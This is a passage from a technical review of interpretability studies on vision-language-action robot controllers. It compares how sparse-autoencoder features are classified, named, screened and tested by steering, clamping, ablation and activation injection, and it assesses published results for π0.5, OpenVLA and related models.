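Because general features are so rare, even a small rate of labelling errors could greatly change their count. If 5% of the 2,012 "memorised" labels in π0.5's layer 5 were wrong, that layer would have about 130 general features instead of 32. A perfect score on 30 easy examples can't rule that out. A better test would draw features at random, hide their statistics from the labellers, and keep the ambiguous ones.

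Swann and colleagues say they probably undercounted general features and give two examples. The home-position feature fires only once per episode, and its published statistics give a probability of 0.27. The lid-grasping feature fires in 22.6% of DROID episodes and stays active for 99% of the episode on average, so its probability is 0.18. They suggest adjusting coverage for the dataset's diversity or adding a measure of consistency across scenes.

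Both examples also show a problem with the onset count. The average peaks are 0.037 and 0.065, below the threshold of 0.1 for an onset, so under the published definition, most episodes in which these features fire should have no onsets. Yet the published count is exactly 1.00 for each feature. Anyone who rebuilds the screen will need to choose the threshold carefully.

A simple repair is to count only the episodes in which the relevant event takes place. Coverage then becomes

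$$c_{\text{event}} = \frac{\text{episodes with the event in which the feature fires}}{\text{episodes with the event}}.$$

For the lid feature, this share is 116/135, or 86%, compared with 22.6% over all episodes, using "lid" in the instruction as a proxy for the event. A feature for keeping clear of hands should be measured the same way, because hands may appear in very few recordings. The auditor should also calculate the share separately for each task and scene, since a single task could supply most of the events and account for a high overall figure.

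Mai and colleagues add three measures to the four statistics: how closely a feature's direction matches later activations, whether the feature tends to stay active over the following steps, and how well its strength predicts the next actions. Their classifier separates memorised features from two general kinds, those that reflect the present situation and those that anticipate what comes next. This classifier also learns from features that people labelled by hand. The link to future actions helps researchers choose what to test, but a feature can predict a movement without causing it if both depend on the same image.

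### Names that have to hold in new episodes

Ahmed and colleagues, who dispute the high share of memorised features, replace the labeller's judgement with a fixed rule in their method, MIND.

Before looking at any activations, they write a list of concepts. Some describe the current state, such as "the bowl is in the gripper", and others describe a decision, such as "the gripper closes next". The simulator can determine whether each concept is true at any moment. Let $F$ be the set of activation vectors on which a feature fires and $X$ the set on which a concept is true. Then

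$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F\cap X|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F\cap X|}{|X|}.$$

Suppose a feature fires 200 times, and the gripper closes next in 190 of those cases. The feature's precision for the concept "gripper closes next" is 0.95. If the gripper closes next 1,000 times in total, the feature's recall is 0.19. A concept can become the feature's name if precision is at least 0.9, recall is at least 0.05 and the feature has fired at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the one with the highest recall becomes the name.

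The rule also uses four thresholds for counting a feature as firing: above zero, or above 10%, 20% or 30% of the feature's maximum strength. This addresses the problem seen with F1129, because a feature that fires strongly at grasps and faintly at many other times can still be named "grasp" at a higher threshold. The name then includes that threshold.

The name and the level are then tested, unchanged, on episodes that weren't used to choose them. The feature has to pass the same thresholds again, in at least five episodes, with no single episode supplying more than half of the firings. For OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues fitted the dictionary and chose the names on nine of the ten tasks in a LIBERO group, using 12 of the 20 starting states. They tested the names on the other eight starting states and on the tenth task.

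The number of names that held depends on the controller, and on whether the paper counts features or concepts:

| Controller | Test episodes | What is counted | Dictionary | Raw coordinates | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three LIBERO groups | New starting states | Features, out of 16,384 | 15–31 for decisions, 13–28 for states | 0 | 0 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | New episodes | Concepts, out of 74 | 37–39 | 22–29 | 14 |
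| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | New episodes | Concepts, out of 74 | 16–23 | 12–14 | 12 |
| π0.5, one task from each LIBERO group | New layouts | Concepts | 42–53 | 13–16 | 8–11 |
| π0.5 on a real robot, pot and lid on a stove | New attempts | Backbone features, out of 8,192 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 on a real robot, stacking cups | New attempts | Backbone features, out of 8,192 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

On OpenVLA's unseen task, names of both kinds also held up for the dictionary, but none did for the alternatives. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues also fitted a dictionary to an untrained copy of OpenVLA with random weights. In that dictionary, 84% of the features went unused and none of the rest had a name that held up, so the result isn't explained just by grasps looking alike on camera. Two dictionaries trained from different seeds shared 81% to 83% of their named features.

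The advantage is smaller in LingBot-VLA, a controller with a separate action expert. Ahmed and colleagues studied that expert, where even random directions can predict some of the coming movement. For pressing a bell, one of the two dictionaries yielded 16 named concepts, compared with 14 for the raw coordinates.

### Whether MIND overturns the count

These results don't give a share comparable to 98.43%, because Swann and colleagues assign every active feature to one of two classes, while MIND tests whether a feature matches something on a list. A feature that MIND leaves unnamed could be memorised, unreadable or general in a way that the list doesn't cover.

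The shares are similar where they can be roughly compared. The OpenVLA ranges imply at most 59 features whose names are accurate, or 0.36% of the dictionary. Swann and colleagues labelled 0.45% of OpenVLA's features general. MIND found more such features, but its dictionary was much larger.

The share also depends on the counting rule. For the stove task on the real robot, the 28 named backbone features are 0.34% of the dictionary. That count excludes concepts that hold at every image patch. Including them adds as many as 122 features and raises the share to about 1.8%, but random directions were also given 78 names of that kind, so most of the extra names may mean little. Many features can also share a concept. In the LIBERO tests with π0.5, the failure monitor read 4,425 named features that covered only 31 concepts.

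Ahmed and colleagues are therefore right that these controllers contain features that keep their meaning in new episodes, and that a fixed rule with a held-out test is better than inspection by eye. They have not shown that most features are general, or that Swann and colleagues' share would fall much if the method changed.

A feature can be narrower than its name suggests, even if the name holds up in later tests. Suppose nine tasks contain equally many grasps, and a feature fires at half of the grasps in one task and nowhere else. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/18, or 0.056, so it is named "grasp". The name could still hold at the eight new starting states if the feature fired in the same task again, and only the tenth task would show that the name is too broad.

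A feature that depends on the scene could keep its name in the unseen tenth task, because OpenVLA ran LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal, and each of these groups has only one scene. In the π0.5 test, the experimenters moved every movable object by up to 12 or 13 centimetres and rotated it, far more than LIBERO normally does. This helps to separate objects from their usual places, but each test used a task that the dictionary had already seen. An auditor could combine the two designs and add a new scene. She should also require a minimum recall in every task, not just across all tasks combined.

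### Starting from the robot's movements

MIND needs a list of concepts, which can leave out what the network tracks. Instead of a list, Jin and colleagues use turning points in the gripper's path, typically four to seven per episode. They group these points within each task by how the scene looks, the state of the arm and the stage of the episode. A group counts as an event if it appears in at least half of the task's episodes.

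Every active feature then gets a score for how sharply its activity changes around each event. For an event at timestep $t$, the score is

$$s=\max\left(0,\ \sum_{\delta=-5}^{5}\tilde q(\delta)\,\bar z_{t+\delta}\right),$$

where $\bar z$ is the feature's strength, averaged over positions that belong to the same timestep, and $\tilde q$ is a template for a brief pulse, a switch on or a switch off. Each template sums to zero, so a constant activation scores nothing.

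With a shorter window of two timesteps on either side, the pulse template is roughly (−0.48, 0.12, 0.72, 0.12, −0.48). A feature with strengths (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.72. A feature that stays at 5 throughout scores zero, although its average strength is 25 times as high. For each event within an episode, the method keeps the best-fitting template. It then averages the scores over episodes, and then over events.

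Screening features by when they fire changes which ones a researcher would test. For each of the four LIBERO groups, Jin and colleagues compared the top five OpenVLA features that change at the robot's turning points with the top five by average activity. The two lists shared only 5% of their features, compared with about half in π0.5. A screen based on average activity alone would therefore have missed almost all the top OpenVLA features that change at these turning points.

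But a feature can have a high average score without being broad. A feature that scores 1 at four events and 0 at 36 others averages 0.1, and so does a feature that scores 0.1 at all 40. The breadth formula used earlier for effects can separate them when applied to event scores, giving 0.1 for the first feature and 1 for the second. The auditor also needs labels to compare the same kind of event across tasks. Jin and colleagues had a vision-language model assign each OpenVLA event a phase, such as contact or release, but they used those labels only for inspection, not for ranking.

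The top of the ranking can be unstable. Among three dictionaries trained from different seeds on LIBERO-Goal, any two shared at most two of their top five features, although the overall rankings were similar. A feature missing from one shortlist may just have ranked below a similar one.

Events taken from the gripper's path also exclude anything that leaves the path unchanged, such as an object slipping. To assess her hand feature, the auditor needs to examine cases where a person reaches into the workspace and the arm carries on as before, but the method may record no event in those cases. She could add the moment when the hand appears as an event.

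### From breadth of firing to breadth of control

Knowing when a feature fires is more useful for ruling out its control over a task than for establishing it. Removing a feature that never fires during a task changes nothing, so removal can affect only the tasks in which the feature fires. For example, a feature that fires only when the robot is at a stove can't be what makes it careful with knives, unless something forces the feature on.

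That limit is only as reliable as the dictionary, so the auditor should check the pre-TopK scores and the reconstruction error before treating a feature's failure to fire as evidence.

A feature that fires broadly, like the home-position feature, doesn't necessarily control behavior broadly. Even a precisely named feature may not have the effect its name suggests. In π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues found features that predicted movement in one direction but drove the arm the opposite way when strengthened.

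A feature selected from one task can also affect other tasks. When Jin and colleagues suppressed features selected from one task's events, success fell about as much in a different task as in the original one. This suggests that many of those features contribute to movements shared by several tasks, though only an intervention could have revealed it.

The auditor should therefore use these screens to choose a varied sample, not just the features with the highest scores. For the hand feature, she could take candidates that fire in most episodes with a hand, including some that fire once and some that stay active for a long time. She should add some features that the classifier labels memorised and some active features chosen at random, then finalise the list before changing the network. If changing the features labelled memorised alters the arm's movement in as many new tasks as changing those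 labelled general, the screen has not measured how broadly a feature controls the policy.

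## Changing one feature while the robot runs

The auditor has a final list of candidate features and knows when each one fires. To learn what a feature does, she has to change its strength while the robot works and watch the arm. The test has to be closed-loop, meaning the robot keeps running, because every altered movement changes the next camera image. A test on recorded images wouldn't show whether a small change in movement builds up over many steps or the controller cancels it by steering back once the image shows the arm off course.

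### Adding, fixing and removing

Steering adds a fixed amount of a feature's direction to the activation. If $\mathbf{y}$ is the activation at some layer, $\mathbf{v}$ the feature's direction, with length one, and $\alpha$ the chosen strength, the altered activation is

$$\mathbf{y}' = \mathbf{y} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}.$$

Clamping sets the feature to a chosen strength $c$, whatever its strength was before. Ablation sets it to zero. If the feature's current strength is $z$, the two changes are

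$$\mathbf{y}' = \mathbf{y} + (c - z)\,\mathbf{v} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{y}' = \mathbf{y} - z\,\mathbf{v}.$$

Suppose a feature has a strength of 2 at some moment, and its highest recorded strength is 6. Steering with $\alpha = 3$ adds 3 units of its direction. Clamping it to 9, which is 1.5 times its highest recorded strength, adds 7 units, and ablation subtracts 2. If the feature's strength is 0, steering still adds 3, clamping adds 9 and ablation does nothing. Ablation therefore tests how the network itself uses the feature, while steering and clamping test what the feature can make the robot do.

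All three formulas change the activation along only one direction. This is safer than replacing the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which would also discard whatever the dictionary did not capture.

### From a prediction to a table of effects

Before changing a feature, the auditor should write down what effect she expects, in which direction, and how she will measure it. For the hand feature, she might predict that strengthening it will increase the smallest distance between the arm and the person's hand. Without a written prediction, she could treat the arm stopping, slowing down or swinging away as equally good evidence of caution.

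She also needs to use the same strength in every task. If she tuned it separately for each task, with enough tries she would probably find a setting at which the feature seems to work. She can choose the strength on the tasks she used to find the feature and then keep it fixed. She should express it as a multiple of the feature's maximum or a fraction of the activation's length, because the same $\alpha$ can be a strong push in one layer and a weak one in another. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that a fixed push had less effect in the later layers of π0 and π0-FAST (a version of π0 that outputs action tokens), perhaps partly because activations grow longer with depth.

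The effect of steering a feature can depend more on its layer than on the feature itself. Swann and colleagues steered π0.5 with ten randomly chosen features in each of eight layers, at $\alpha = 300$, for five episodes per feature. The arm moved much farther when they steered the earliest layer of the action expert than when they steered later layers or the backbone. If an auditor compares features from different layers, any difference in their effects may therefore come mostly from the layers.

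For this reason she has to repeat each test with random directions of equal size, added at the same layer, positions and moments. These runs show how much the arm moves in response to any disturbance at that layer. One random direction is too few. With 19, a feature no different from them would have the largest effect by luck 1 time in 20. Random directions can also be too weak a comparison, since later layers may barely respond to most of them, so she should also test other active features from the same dictionary.

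The results go into a table of effects, from which she can calculate breadth and sign agreement. In this invented example, the numbers are the smallest distance between the arm and a hand, in centimetres:

| Task with a hand nearby | Unaltered | Feature strengthened | Random directions, average | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put soup in basket | 6 | 15 | 7 | +8 |
| Open drawer | 5 | 12 | 5 | +7 |
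| Wipe table | 8 | 9 | 8 | +1 |
| Pass pan to a person | 7 | 3 | 6 | −3 |

The effect is the third column minus the fourth. Breadth is 0.73 and sign agreement is 0.68. On average, the arm stayed about 3 centimetres farther from the hand, a modest improvement, but in the last task it came closer to the person. An auditor who tested only the first two tasks would have concluded that this feature keeps the arm away from hands.

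### Hovering above the object, or skipping it

Swann and colleagues steered two features from layer 5 of π0.5's backbone in LIBERO, starting at the tenth timestep and continuing to the end of the episode. One of them, F128, fires just before a grasp. They strengthened it in three tasks: moving a bowl from a drawer to a plate, turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it, and putting soup in a basket. In each task, the arm went to the right object and hovered above it without picking it up.

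F1902 fires while the robot carries something and grows stronger as the arm nears the destination. Swann and colleagues strengthened it in the bowl and soup tasks and in a third task, putting a white mug on a plate. Every time, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination. In the soup task, the arm ran into the basket and pushed it aside.

The contrast between the two features is the most convincing part of this experiment. On the two tasks used to test both features, steering one kept the arm above the object, while steering the other sent it past the object to the destination. Damage to the network alone would be unlikely to produce two such different behaviours, each of which fits the moments when the feature normally fires. Swann and colleagues also note that the robot kept acting purposefully under strong steering, usually by approaching relevant objects or trying another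 part of the task.

The experiment was small, however. Swann and colleagues describe the arm's paths rather than counting successes, and they did not run random directions in the same tasks for comparison. They also chose two features that worked well, while many others fired cleanly but did not work well when changed. To explain those failures, they suggest that later layers may transform the change in complicated ways, or that a feature can predict a movement without causing it. Features that their classifier labelled memorised also had mixed effects. Some pushed the arm in a particular direction, and others seemed to make it replay a demonstration.

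These experiments took place in simulation. According to Grant and colleagues, later work by the same team used autoencoder features to influence which object π0.5 chose on a real robot arm when the instruction was empty.

### Fourteen clamps in OpenVLA

Ahmed and colleagues ran a better-controlled test in their work on MIND. They took features in layer 20 of OpenVLA that each stood for a movement, such as "move up", and clamped them to 1.5 times their maximum at every step. They tested each feature in the unseen tenth task of a LIBERO group, with six to eight starting states per group, and measured the share of steps in which the robot's action went in the named direction.

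In 12 of 14 cases, clamping a single feature raised that share from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. Eleven of these 12 cases were movements, and the other was a turn of the wrist. In the 11 movement cases, the arm was 5 to 22 centimetres from its normal path along the named axis after 20 steps. Clamping other active features to the same multiple, or using random directions of equal size, raised the share by no more than 0.08 in any of the 12 cases. The table shows five of the 14 cases.

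| LIBERO group and movement | Unaltered | One feature | Other features | Random direction | Several features with the same name, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, up | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Goal, +y | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Spatial, −x | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Spatial, down | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Object, down | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

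In the last two rows, a single feature was not enough. Summing several features named "down" worked every time, so the network seems to spread that movement over more than one dictionary feature. Summing is not always better, as the −x row shows.

This is strong evidence that the features can move the arm as their names suggest, but weaker evidence about how many tasks they affect. The 14 cases cover only seven different movements, because some movements appear in more than one LIBERO group. "Move down", for example, appears once in each of three groups. Each group has its own fine-tuned version of OpenVLA and its own dictionary, so the three "down" features come from three different networks. Ahmed and colleagues clamped each feature in one task, a new task in a familiar scene, so they measured its effect there but not across tasks.

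A "move up" feature is also an easy candidate for a policy-level feature, because every task needs upward movements and a direction close to the motor command could produce them whatever the robot is trying to do. Ahmed and colleagues found that a direction fitted to labelled movements by regression worked about as well as the single features in the 12 successful cases. The auditor's hand feature would have to move the arm away from the hand, wherever the hand is, which is harder.

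### A reliable effect with the wrong sign

Ahmed and colleagues ran the same kind of test on π0.5's action expert. When they clamped a feature named for movement along +x, the share of steps in that direction fell from 0.36 to 0.06, while clamping random features gave a share of 0.48. The feature clearly controlled movement along the x axis, but it pushed the arm in the opposite direction from its name.

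The random features are needed to measure this effect properly. The named feature lowered the share by 0.30 compared with the unaltered robot, but by 0.42 compared with random disturbances of the same size.

Ahmed and colleagues then calculated the gradient of the robot's action with respect to the activation. All nine named features that they checked pointed slightly against this gradient, as did the other directions they tested, with cosines between −0.08 and −0.26. Those other directions included four probes trained on labelled movements, so the autoencoder did not cause this. When they clamped a feature that pointed along the gradient, the share of steps along +x rose from 0.36 to 1.00, compared with 0.22 for random features. That feature's label was −x, though it was too imprecise to be named under their rule. The clamp also reduced the task's success rate from 100% to zero.

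They conclude that the inversion comes from the way π0.5 encodes its decisions, but they do not identify a mechanism. One possible explanation lies in flow matching. At each refinement step the action expert receives a partly finished draft of the movement, $a^{\tau}$, and has to output the direction from the noise to the demonstrated movement $a$. From the definition of the draft, that direction is

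$$a - \omega = \frac{a - a^{\tau}}{1-\tau}.$$

If a feature represents how far the draft already goes along +x, strengthening it would make the expert subtract more of that movement, which would push the arm towards −x. The feature would still predict movement along +x, because good drafts resemble the final movement. Ahmed and colleagues did not test this idea.

The sign of a feature's effect matters most when someone changes the feature to control the robot. If strengthening a feature has the opposite effect to its name, an engineer who strengthened "move away from the hand" would reliably drive the arm towards the hand. A monitor that only reads the feature would not have this problem, since the name still predicts the movement correctly.

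The inversion also shows that the two scores can miss an error in the auditor's account of a feature. If a feature has an effect of −0.42 in every task, its breadth and sign agreement are both 1, because sign agreement measures only whether the effects point the same way. The feature would reasonably qualify as policy-level, but the auditor's account of what it does would be backwards, and she could discover the mistake only by checking the prediction she wrote down beforehand.

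### Speed, height and the choice of object

Steering does not require a sparse autoencoder. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, 2025) tested fixing the activity of chosen MLP neurons in OpenVLA and π0, in LIBERO and on a real robot arm. According to Grant and colleagues, this changed the arm's speed and how high it lifted objects.

Buurmeijer and colleagues start from a linear probe, which they call an observer, with direction $\mathbf{w}$. It predicts a property of the robot's behaviour, such as the height of a lift, from the average activation.

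If the prediction $\hat\xi$ falls below a minimum $\xi_{\min}$, their controller adds the smallest vector that brings it up to that minimum,

$$\mathbf{u} = (\xi_{\min} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{\mathbf{w}}{\|\mathbf{w}\|^2},$$

to every position in the sequence. A similar formula applies to a maximum, and if the prediction is already within bounds the controller adds nothing. For example, let $\mathbf{w}$ be (3, 4), the predicted lift 0.05 metres and the minimum 0.20. The squared length of $\mathbf{w}$ is 25, so the controller adds 0.15/25 times (3, 4), or (0.018, 0.024), which raises the prediction by exactly 0.15. Ordinary steering would add the same vector whether or not the robot needed it.

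The formula guarantees the probe's prediction but not the robot's movement. To test the movement, Buurmeijer and colleagues ran π0.5 ten times on each of the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, requiring the robot to lift objects by at most 10 centimetres or at least 20. Their controller met each limit far more often than the unaltered robot did, and the robot still completed most tasks. Häon's method met the upper limit in about 74% of runs and the lower limit in none. Its "height" direction could therefore keep the arm low but not raise it enough, at least in π0.5, which Häon had not tested.

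They also tried to change how the robot grasped things and which object it chose. The first row below comes from 100 simulated runs per method, and the others come from 50 runs each on a real arm.

| Preferred behaviour | Unaltered | Reworded instruction | Häon's method | Observer and controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
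| Choose a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These are the clearest practical successes of steering in VLAs so far, and they cover choices as well as movements. But they don't show that π0.5 has one feature for safe objects. Each row concerns a different choice, and on the real arm Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted the observers to the same 50 unaltered runs that supplied the baseline. An observer that separates bananas from forks need not separate glass bowls from plastic ones. They could test for a broader feature by fitting an observer on the blender task and using it unchanged on the oven task.

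The lift limits come closer to testing scope because they cover ten tasks. But all ten involve moving a bowl to a plate in one scene. The result suggests that the direction controls lifting in that kind of task, but doesn't show whether it would work for a pan or a drawer.

### When removal changes nothing

Steering can succeed with a feature the robot never needs, so the auditor should also remove features and see what fails. Grant and colleagues did this on a large scale with features they had linked to concepts such as motions, objects and places. Removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task pairs. They take this as a sign of redundancy, with several features carrying the same concept.

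A toy example shows how redundancy could hide a real driver. Suppose the gripper closes when a signal $s$ reaches 1, and two features with strengths $z_1$ and $z_2$ both feed it:

$$s = \min(1,\; z_1 + z_2).$$

When both strengths are 1, removing either feature alone leaves $s$ at 1, and the robot grasps as before. Removing both stops it from grasping. An auditor who removed features one at a time would measure no effect from either one in any task, even though the pair controls every grasp.

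Redundancy can make a feature look narrower than it is. For example, either of two features may be enough to make the robot grasp an object. If only the first fires when the robot grasps a lid, but both fire when it grasps a can, removing the first spoils the lid task and leaves the can task intact. An auditor would then label the first feature as specific to the lid task, although it contributes to both grasps.

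But finding no effect is also weak evidence for redundancy. The feature may play no part in the behaviour, or it may not have fired in that task, so there was nothing to remove. The test may also have been too small. A drop from 18 successes in 20 episodes to 15 could easily be luck. The auditor can check in the recordings whether the feature fired, then remove it together with others that fire at the same moments. If removing the group changes the behaviour but removing each member alone does not, redundancy is the likely reason. Ahmed and colleagues' "down" features suggest that such groups exist in OpenVLA, since their sum moved the arm much more reliably than one of them alone.

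Adding a feature is less vulnerable to this problem. In the toy example, adding either feature when both are inactive closes the gripper. If adding a feature has the predicted effect but removing it has none, the network may have a substitute for it, or may do the job another way without ever relying on the feature. Removing the group would help distinguish these two cases.

### When removing almost anything stops the robot

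Grant and colleagues found the opposite in some parts of some controllers. In most layers of π0.5's action expert and of the network that generates GR00T N1.5's movements, removing a feature lowered the task's success rate by at least 50 percentage points (for instance, from 90% to 40%) in at least 40% of feature-task pairs. The share was below 10% at almost every layer of OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and SmolVLA's action expert.

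Judged by success rates alone, many features in π0.5's action expert would look important. If 40% of removals caused failure in any given task, purely by chance and independently across tasks, a feature's removal would cause failure in all four tasks with probability $0.4^4$, or 2.6%. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, about 105 would then look like drivers of the whole policy. Real failures probably aren't independent, and removing a feature that makes up a large part of the activation might well break every task, which would make the number higher.

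Jin and colleagues found the same fragility in π0.5's action expert. In their tests, suppressing features selected from one task harmed another task about as much as the first. General damage could also explain this result. Testing a matched random change in both tasks would help show whether the harm came from general damage or from disrupting movements the tasks share.

To tell whether changing a feature controls the robot or just damages its behaviour, the auditor can change the feature gradually, as well as measure the behaviour she predicted instead of success. Buurmeijer and colleagues added increasing amounts of their probe directions to π0 and π0-FAST over 50 LIBERO episodes, and the average movement changed in step with the amount for all six continuous parts of the action. Damage is a hard explanation to support here, because it would more likely leave the robot normal up to some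 point and then disrupt everything. The gripper responded less regularly, as expected for a command that is either open or closed.

An auditor who finds no single feature driving the policy in X-VLA or SmolVLA has still learned little about whether a whole layer drives it. In X-VLA, few removals of a single feature did serious harm, but setting any one whole layer to zero reduced success to 0% in all four LIBERO groups. In SmolVLA, the robot often still succeeded without a whole layer of the action expert. Its average success fell only from 74.8% to 71.0% on LIBERO-Goal, though it fell from 41.2% to 19.2% on the longest tasks.

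### From three tasks to the whole policy

Swann and colleagues say that steering general features "can be applied across tasks and scenes". That is true of F128 and F1902 in the three tasks they tried, but three tasks are too few to support the much larger claim that the two features drive the robot's whole policy.

Suppose a feature works in a share $p$ of all the tasks a robot might face, and an auditor tests it in three tasks drawn at random. It works in all three with probability $p^3$. If $p$ is 0.4, that probability is 6.4%, so three successes cannot rule out, at the usual 5% level, that the feature fails in most tasks. Fourteen successes in 14 tasks would rule out any share below about 0.81. To rule out every share up to 0.95, the auditor would need 59 successes without a failure.

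Those figures assume that the tasks were drawn at random, but the three tasks were far from a random sample. All three involved picking something up and putting it somewhere else. They were also among the 40 LIBERO tasks that supplied the recordings for the dictionary, so none was new to the search. Adding more tasks of the same kind would improve the figures but would not test the claim much more rigorously.

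The three published tasks fit both a "pre-grasp" and a "hover" reading of F128, so it would be more useful to steer the feature in tasks where the two readings predict different behavior. If F128 represents being in position above something to be grasped, strengthening it while the robot opens a drawer might make the arm stop at the handle. The same change should have little effect when the robot pushes a plate across the table, where there is nothing to grasp. If the arm instead rises to the same height in every task, "hover" would describe the result better than "pre-grasp".

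Each experiment so far supplies part of this evidence. Ahmed and colleagues used an unseen task and matched controls, but tested each feature on only one task. Swann and colleagues tested several tasks without those controls, and Buurmeijer and colleagues tested lifting in ten tasks that shared a scene. The results make policy-level features plausible, especially for basic movements. None of these studies tested one feature at one strength across varied new tasks and scenes, with random directions as controls.

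### The basket or the place where it stands

Grant and colleagues object that steering one feature cannot distinguish an object from its usual place, and testing more tasks would not by itself answer this objection. When F1902 sends the arm to the basket in LIBERO's standard scenes, the arm would take the same path whether the feature meant "go to the destination" or "go to this point on the table".

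The same doubt applies to the blender test on the real arm. If the banana usually lay on one side, a probe for "banana" could have learned to detect that side instead. Buurmeijer and colleagues do not report whether the banana and the fork changed places.

The auditor could answer the objection by steering in an altered scene. She could move the basket 15 centimetres, put a bowl in its old place and then strengthen F1902. If the arm goes to the basket, the feature uses the basket's current position. If it goes to the bowl, she can remove the bowl and repeat the run. If the arm still goes to the empty spot, it is following a stored location; otherwise, it was probably responding to the bowl.

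The unaltered controller must be able to find the moved basket, since otherwise the arm would go to the old place with or without steering. The experiment must also test steering along random directions, because any disturbance might make the controller revert to the movement most common in its training. If random directions send the arm to the old place as often as F1902 does, the result shows a general tendency of the controller rather than an effect specific to the feature.

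She should then repeat the test with other destinations, such as a plate and a stove, each moved away from its usual position. A policy-level feature for carrying things to their destination should lead the arm to all of them. A feature tied to one location would fail once the destination moved, and a feature tied to baskets would still lead the arm to a moved basket but wouldn't help with the plate.

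Some controllers meet the first precaution. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 for a real arm, and when they moved an object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position, the controller went to the new position without any intervention. They used this setup to test replacing whole activations, not steering a single feature.

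## Moving activations from one task into another

Steering changes one feature and leaves the rest of the computation in place. Grant and colleagues made a much larger change by recording what a group of layers computed during one task and writing it into the same layers while the robot attempted a different task in a different scene. If the recording contains a goal, such as getting the soup into the basket, the robot might pursue that goal in the new scene, wherever the basket is. If it contains a path, the arm should retrace that path.

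### Replaying one episode inside another

Call the recorded task A and the task that the robot now attempts B. A researcher runs A until it succeeds and saves the activations $H_t^{A,(\ell)}$ of each chosen layer $\ell$ at every timestep $t$. She then starts B, with B's scene and instruction, and at every timestep makes the replacement

$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)} .$$

Activation injection moves activations from one task into another and runs the remaining layers as usual. It extends activation patching, which makes the same kind of swap within a single pass through the network. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) scores each single-pass swap by its effect on the flow-matching error, the gap between the predicted and the correct refinement of a movement. Injection continues for a whole episode, so the altered movements change what the cameras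 show next.

Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations during one task (A) and used them to overwrite its activations during another (B). They did this in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, at all 50 action positions. In fewer than 5% of episodes, the recording from A ended before B did, and the policy ran the rest of the episode without overwriting.

### The override rate

To decide which task the arm followed, Grant and colleagues compare its movement with two others: the recorded movement from A, and the movement from an unaltered run of B. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They compute

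$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^{A}) - \cos(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^{B}),$$

where $a_t^{\text{inj}}$ is the movement under injection. Suppose A's movement is (1, 0), B's is (0, 1) and the injected one is (0.9, 0.3). The two similarities are 0.95 and 0.32, so $\Delta_t$ is 0.63 and the arm is following A.

Sometimes A and B call for nearly the same movement, for instance when both begin by lowering the arm, and then $\Delta_t$ is close to zero whatever the injection did. Grant and colleagues therefore leave out a tie band of $\tau = 0.05$ on either side of zero. The override rate is the share of the remaining cases that favour A:

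$$\mathrm{OR} = \Pr\left[\Delta_t > \tau \;\middle|\; |\Delta_t| > \tau\right].$$

In an invented example of ten cases, four have a difference of 0.6, one has −0.3, one has 0.02 and four have −0.01. The five cases at 0.02 and −0.01 fall inside the tie band. Four of the other five favour A, so the override rate is 80%. The tie-inclusive rate counts every case with a positive difference, which gives five out of ten, or 50%.

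### Results for five controllers

The formula applies to single steps, but the published error bars are calculated with each episode as one observation, so the rates are best read as fractions of episodes.

| Controller | Injected episodes | Success at task B | Override rate | Tie-inclusive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% (52.8% by gripper velocity) |
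| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% (by gripper velocity) |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

Only π0.5 has a high rate that hardly depends on how ties are treated, because just 0.3% of its cases fall inside the tie band. In X-VLA, 60% do, so its 99.8% rate describes only the other 40%. With ties included, X-VLA's rate is 39.5%. It would be about 70% if the tied cases had split evenly between the two tasks, so almost none of them leaned even slightly towards A.

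Only 5.6% of GR00T N1.5's cases are ties, too few to explain its fall from 57.0% to 6.7%. The 6.7% figure comes from a different measure, which compares the gripper's direction of travel instead of the whole action vector, and from 180 episodes instead of 270. By that measure, the injected robot almost never followed A.

Two of the overall rates are also averages of very different results. For SmolVLA, injection into the action expert gave 78.6% and injection into the backbone gave 25.6%. For GR00T N1.5, the rate was 85.6% on LIBERO-Goal, 52.2% on LIBERO-Object and 33.3% on the long tasks. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's lower rate to the way it interleaves its backbone and expert, but it may also reflect a weaker intervention. In SmolVLA they could replace only what each layer's MLP adds, and the rest of the activation passed through unchanged.

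Random vectors of the same length as the recorded activation serve as a baseline for π0.5. They gave an override rate of 50% over 50 episodes and 45.5% in a repeat with 200. Injecting A's activations therefore has an effect that an equally large random disturbance does not.

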